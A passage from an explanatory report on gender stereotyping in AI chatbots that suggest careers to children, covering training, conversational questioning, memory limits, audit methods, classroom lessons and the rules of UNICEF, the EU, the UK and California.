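Instructions can overcorrect too. When Rotar and colleagues repeated the test with news and named gender in the instruction, the request for "her" brought up more stories about women's achievements and women's sport. A careers chatbot with a similar instruction might give Nell a talk about women in science when she asked about animals. A company should test the exact wording on the exact model it uses, and again whenever the model changes.

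### Further training

Training seems more dependable than instructions. Reinforcement learning made harmful stereotypes much rarer in OpenAI's models, and Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues found something similar in five Llama models. They sent the models a total of 300,000 requests for jobs an unemployed friend might look for, varying the friend's pronouns and home country. The models trained to follow instructions showed the least gender bias. In the best of them, every category of work had about the same mix of genders.

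The researchers treated an equal mix as fair, which amounts to ignoring gender, and acknowledge that other definitions are possible. They also found that a model could look balanced on gender alone and still be biased for some combinations of gender and country. A test that compares all girls with all boys could therefore miss unfair advice to girls from certain countries.

Equal lists don't help when a chatbot agrees with a child's own stereotype. *Debias It Yourself* (2026) describes teaching models to respond to stereotyped remarks in steps, including identifying the stereotype and turning to evidence about the individual. In one example, the model responds to a remark that non-binary people can't lead companies by saying that leadership should be judged on skills, experience and behaviour. If a nine-year-old boy said that nursing was for girls, a chatbot with this training might call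 that a stereotype and ask whether he likes looking after people. It would need to say this gently to avoid lecturing him.

### Asking first

Before suggesting anything, a chatbot could ask Nell whether she likes drawing animals, looking after them, or finding out how they live. Her answer would be a much better basis for its suggestions than her sex.

There is some evidence that models stereotype less when they learn about a person through conversation. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, had seven models predict how individual people had answered a survey about their values. The models got either a short profile, with details such as age, education and occupation, or a conversation. The researchers counted how often a prediction was closer to the typical answers of the person's group than the person's real answers were. Ordinary variation among people would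 give a rate of about 50%. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was 81% with profiles and 32% with conversations.

But after conversations about careers, GPT-5.1's predictions matched individuals' real answers slightly less well than when it knew nothing about them (an average correlation of 0.54, compared with 0.58). AI models also wrote the main set of conversations, and the profiles didn't include gender. The study is a reason to avoid summing Nell up with a few labels, but a chatbot that asks her questions could still misunderstand the answers.

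The educators saw this risk. One teacher warned that if an activity felt like a standardised test, pupils might click through it and produce "junk data". The homeschooling father wanted someone to check the AI's conclusions with the pupil.

### Remembering less

A chatbot's memory makes a misunderstanding more serious, because something Nell types at nine could affect the jobs the chatbot suggests when she is twelve. One of the educators wanted the system to keep a record of each pupil's interests and choices, while another rejected stored data because of school privacy rules. A third suggested that pupils download their own notes and upload them next time, but thought they might find this a nuisance.

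Stored profiles can also affect answers that should be the same for everyone. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) reports that adding a user profile significantly changed the performance of 11 of 15 models on tests of emotional understanding. Several strong models performed differently for wealthy, well-connected users than for users who faced economic or social barriers. The models' emotional advice also differed by age and gender. The paper recommends that developers check for such gaps before they add memory to a product. Its tests weren't about jobs, but the recommendation applies to careers advice too.

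A cautious product for children would not store gender and would let old interests expire. It might forget Nell's love of drawing after a year unless she mentioned it again. This wouldn't remove every clue to her gender, since recent topics can also reveal it, but it would stop a passing interest from influencing the answers she gets throughout school.

### Varied examples and longer tests

For stories, a developer can have an ordinary program pick each character's sex at random and put it in the request, rather than leave the choice to the model. Over many stories this would give an even split between boys and girls, provided the model follows the request. The model could still put the boys in forests and the girls in kitchens, so the program would have to vary settings and jobs as well.

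Most audits cover a single answer, but a child who gets a list of jobs often replies. Eloundou and colleagues explain that researchers can't simply replay a whole chat with a different name, because if the chatbot's first answer changes, the user's later messages might have changed too.

Researchers can avoid this problem by scripting the child's side of the conversation. *Reading Between the Prompts* used 14,000 conversations built from templates. In one script, Nell might turn down the first two jobs, ask what an engineer does, and then ask whether it is hard. By using the same script for a boy, researchers could see whether the chatbot made engineering sound harder when the child was a girl. But a scripted child can't get discouraged as a real one might, and if an AI model plays the child instead, it may introduce stereotypes of its own.

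### Lessons for pupils and help for teachers

Lessons in AI literacy can help children see differences that no single chatbot answer reveals, though they can't improve the answers. Suppose each pupil in a class of 30 asks a chatbot for job ideas in ten separate chats, with half the class asking as girls and half as boys. That gives 150 lists for each sex. If the chatbot would list engineer for 45% of girls' requests and 60% of boys', the class has about a three in four chance of finding a statistically significant gap. No published study appears to have measured whether pupils would then treat a chatbot's list more critically.

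Teachers can also use AI to check their own materials. Voutyrakou and Skordoulis (2025), in *Using AI Tools to Enhance Educational Robotics to Bridge the Gender Gap*, asked ChatGPT 3.5 to write gender-neutral robotics activities and to find bias in existing ones, and they report that it could do both. They judged the answers but didn't try the activities with pupils, so we don't know from this study whether girls would enjoy them more. The ChatGPT that suggested fewer STEM jobs to girls in the Danish team's audit also ran on GPT-3.5, so a model may be able to spot bias in someone else's lesson plan and still have a similar bias in its own advice.

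### What the rules cover

International guidance comes closest to covering Nell's question. The ten requirements in UNICEF's *Guidance on AI and Children* (2025) include non-discrimination and support for children's development. The guidance applies to the content AI systems produce, and to systems children use even if they weren't built for children, so it is broad enough to cover a stereotyped list of jobs. The *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, also calls for non-discrimination at every stage of AI that children may use. Neither document is legally binding.

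Only 24 of 138 countries mentioned gender in their national AI strategies, and 18 had substantive measures, according to Carmo in *AI is getting women wrong as gender bias persists, data reveals*.

The European Union's AI Act is binding, and its high-risk uses in education and vocational training include AI intended to decide who gets into a school or course, evaluate what students have learned, assess what level of education someone should receive, or detect cheating in tests. A system that assigned pupils to vocational courses could fall under these rules. A general chatbot that answers Nell at home probably doesn't, because its developer doesn't intend it to make such decisions. The Act also bans AI that exploits age-related vulnerabilities and causes significant harm, but a slightly skewed list of jobs is unlikely to meet that test.

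Under Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code, online services that children are likely to use must collect only the data they need about children, and must switch profiling off by default unless they have a compelling reason not to. These rules could limit what a chatbot stores about Nell, including her sex, but the code sets no standard for which jobs the chatbot suggests.

California's SB 243, an early state law on chatbots and minors, took effect in January 2026 and deals with more serious harms than stereotyping. Companies that run companion chatbots must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also take steps against sexual content for users they know are minors and regularly remind those users to take breaks. A company could comply with all of this even if its chatbot suggested nursing to girls and engineering to boys.

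Company rules have a similar emphasis. OpenAI's guidelines on how its models should behave now include principles for users aged 13 to 17, with a focus on difficult or high-stakes situations. The company has also published teen safety policies that other developers can use. Nell is too young for these rules, because ChatGPT is open only to people aged 13 and over, according to eWeek's *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT*. Yet many younger children use chatbots, some presumably through a parent's account.

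Companies may have little reason to go further on their own. UNICEF's *From principles to practice* reports that some participants in a consultation said there wasn't enough incentive to test AI for child safety and non-discrimination before release. School systems could create that incentive by asking for the results of a matched-prompt audit before they buy a chatbot for their pupils.
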